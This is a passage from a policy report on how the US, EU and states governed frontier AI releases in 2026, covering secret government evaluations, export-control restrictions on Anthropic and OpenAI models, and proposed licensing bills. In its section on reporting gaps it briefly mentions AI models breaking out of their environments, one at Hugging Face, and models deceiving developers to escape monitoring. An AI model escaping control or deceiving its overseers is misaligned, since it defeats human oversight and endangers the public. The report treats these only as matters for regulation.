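2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
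4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often described the 30 days as coming before public release.

Keeping the benchmark classified stops developers from training their models to do well on it, but it also stops outside experts from challenging a poor test or a badly chosen threshold. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biological viruses would not qualify.

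The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government therefore cannot use the order to create a licence, but its powers under other laws are unchanged.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. A White House official said they met the deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies reviewed it in Washington on 4 August, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. Forlini could not tell whether the text was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

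Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers. The government seems to have much less reason to hide the review's timetable, how it chooses partners, or what a company can do if it disagrees.

### How voluntary the reviews were

The government had intervened twice before it finished the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
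| Mid-June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic takes both offline |
| 24 June | OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses the release of GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers; the government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group |
| 30 June | The government lifts its restrictions on Fable 5 |
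| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

The Commerce Department used export controls, which are laws meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the department's order blocked foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline for everyone, including Americans, days after unveiling them.

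Mythos 5 came back first, for a small group of people who defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, stayed offline for several more days. This order makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the model, since Fable 5 was for the public. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the government fixed a serious weakness or overreacted to an ordinary one.

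OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans, and that officials asked it to start with a few trusted partners. OpenAI says only that it shared the partners' participation with the government, but Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed clearance. They say OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback.

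OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but objected to making it the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including defenders. The company also had its own reasons to go slowly. It did not rate GPT-5.6 Sol as Critical for hacking, but it acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also wanted to learn whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Still, OpenAI agreed to the arrangement two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market, which would have made it hard to refuse.

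Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote an AI bill, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an informal licensing regime. Both interventions were short and might have prevented harm, but the government published no criteria, and rejected customers had nowhere to appeal.

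### What the law requires before release

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act let developers decide whether their evidence is enough but require them to publish information. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its Code of Practice describes one way to comply.

| Rule | Due by the time of release | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in December 2026 |
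|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a public report on each new model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar publications | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
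| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a report to the EU's AI Office arguing that the model's risks are acceptable | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |

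The EU, California and New York do not require a regulator's approval before release. The EU comes closest to a veto, because the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of building a leading model. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped it.

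The reporting duties have gaps. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, falls outside the definition. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the earliest of its models' break-ins, so even a 24-hour deadline would have produced no report in that time.

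Publication duties can still change what developers examine. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess. Neither is among the three abilities that the company's Preparedness Framework tracks.

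### The case for mandatory approval

A developer keeps the profits from a release but would pay for only part of a catastrophe. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, for an expected damage of $10 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would gain from releasing the model even though the public would lose far more. Better evidence wouldn't solve this, because the company could know the odds exactly and still choose to release.

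In his November essay, Amodei argued that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution, because a single company that refuses to join can put the public at risk. A regulator can hold every company to the same standard, so developers don't lose customers to competitors who take less care.

The argument is strongest for publishing a model's weights, because no later order could recall them.

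The events of June also suggest that governments will step in whether or not they have a suitable law. LawAI, a research institute, argues that officials were using legally questionable powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI, and were denying the affected company due process. It wants Congress to replace these powers with legislation as soon as possible. A statute could specify the tests, set a deadline for the decision, require published reasons and allow an appeal.

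### The case against it

Critics fear that officials would use the power to approve models for political ends, and they have some evidence. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that courts have split over these designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law. If every model needed government approval, the government would have much more power over a company it disliked.

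Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. A regulator that approves one company's model in a week and holds a rival's for three months might have good technical reasons, but if the tests are classified, outsiders can't check them.

Slow reviews would lengthen the delays that staging already causes, and foreign developers that didn't need approval would gain ground. Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over more customers. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic proposed rules that would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up would be exempt from such rules at first, but they would apply to it just as it began to compete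 with the leaders.

A law with published criteria and a right of appeal should reduce secrecy and favouritism, which were already problems in June, when no approval law existed. Delay is harder to avoid because it comes from the review itself. A legal deadline helps only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to meet it. Otherwise the regulator has to choose between approving models it hasn't properly examined and rejecting models that may be safe.

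### Proposals from the companies and Congress

Developers began to propose their own laws in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure danger. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a plan modelled on aviation alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The plan called for mandatory independent tests and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wanted to go further than Trump's order of the previous week.

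In July, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on frontier AI.

The White House preferred to rely on promises from developers. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed fears about AI as "becoming a panic" in a September interview (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

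These are sensible layers, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start".

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill gave the government the power to block models, but officials would struggle to use it. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

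The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

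The draft therefore placed the burden of proof on the government and set a high standard. In the earlier example, officials who put the chance of grave harm at 10% would probably lose, especially if they couldn't show that the harm was imminent. The draft also barred every other agency or official from suspending a model. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

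Critics also disliked the evaluators' role. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Evaluators would at least have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

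Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's June plan into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it wants. The draft makes more sense as a response to Anthropic losing two models in June without a hearing. A court would have protected the company from that, but a reckless developer would have the same protection.

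### Amodei's November outline and the charge of capture

Amodei's outline of 30 November was considerably tougher. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block both releases and internal use.
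- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Using licensed evaluators would answer Bullock's objection, and the power over internal use would cover models that a company never releases. Amodei also wanted a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". An eventual bill would still have to settle how much evidence officials need and whether they must go to court first, and the leaked draft shows that both details matter.

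Sacks, a Trump ally, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, for example by writing rules that only existing companies can afford to follow. Noah (2026) shared the worry in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

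The charge fits the October draft better than the November outline. The draft's weak audits and removal of stricter state laws would suit the leading companies well. The outline would be less welcome to them, because it would let the government stop Anthropic from using its own models internally and require a waiting period before those models could help build the next ones. But an incumbent might accept even burdensome rules if they hurt its rivals more, so lawmakers should still ask people without a stake in these companies to write the standards. Self-policing, which Sacks prefers, has the same problem because the companies would write all the rules themselves.

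Other critics thought the outline was too weak. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Newsweek that some Republicans may be willing to work with them on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house.
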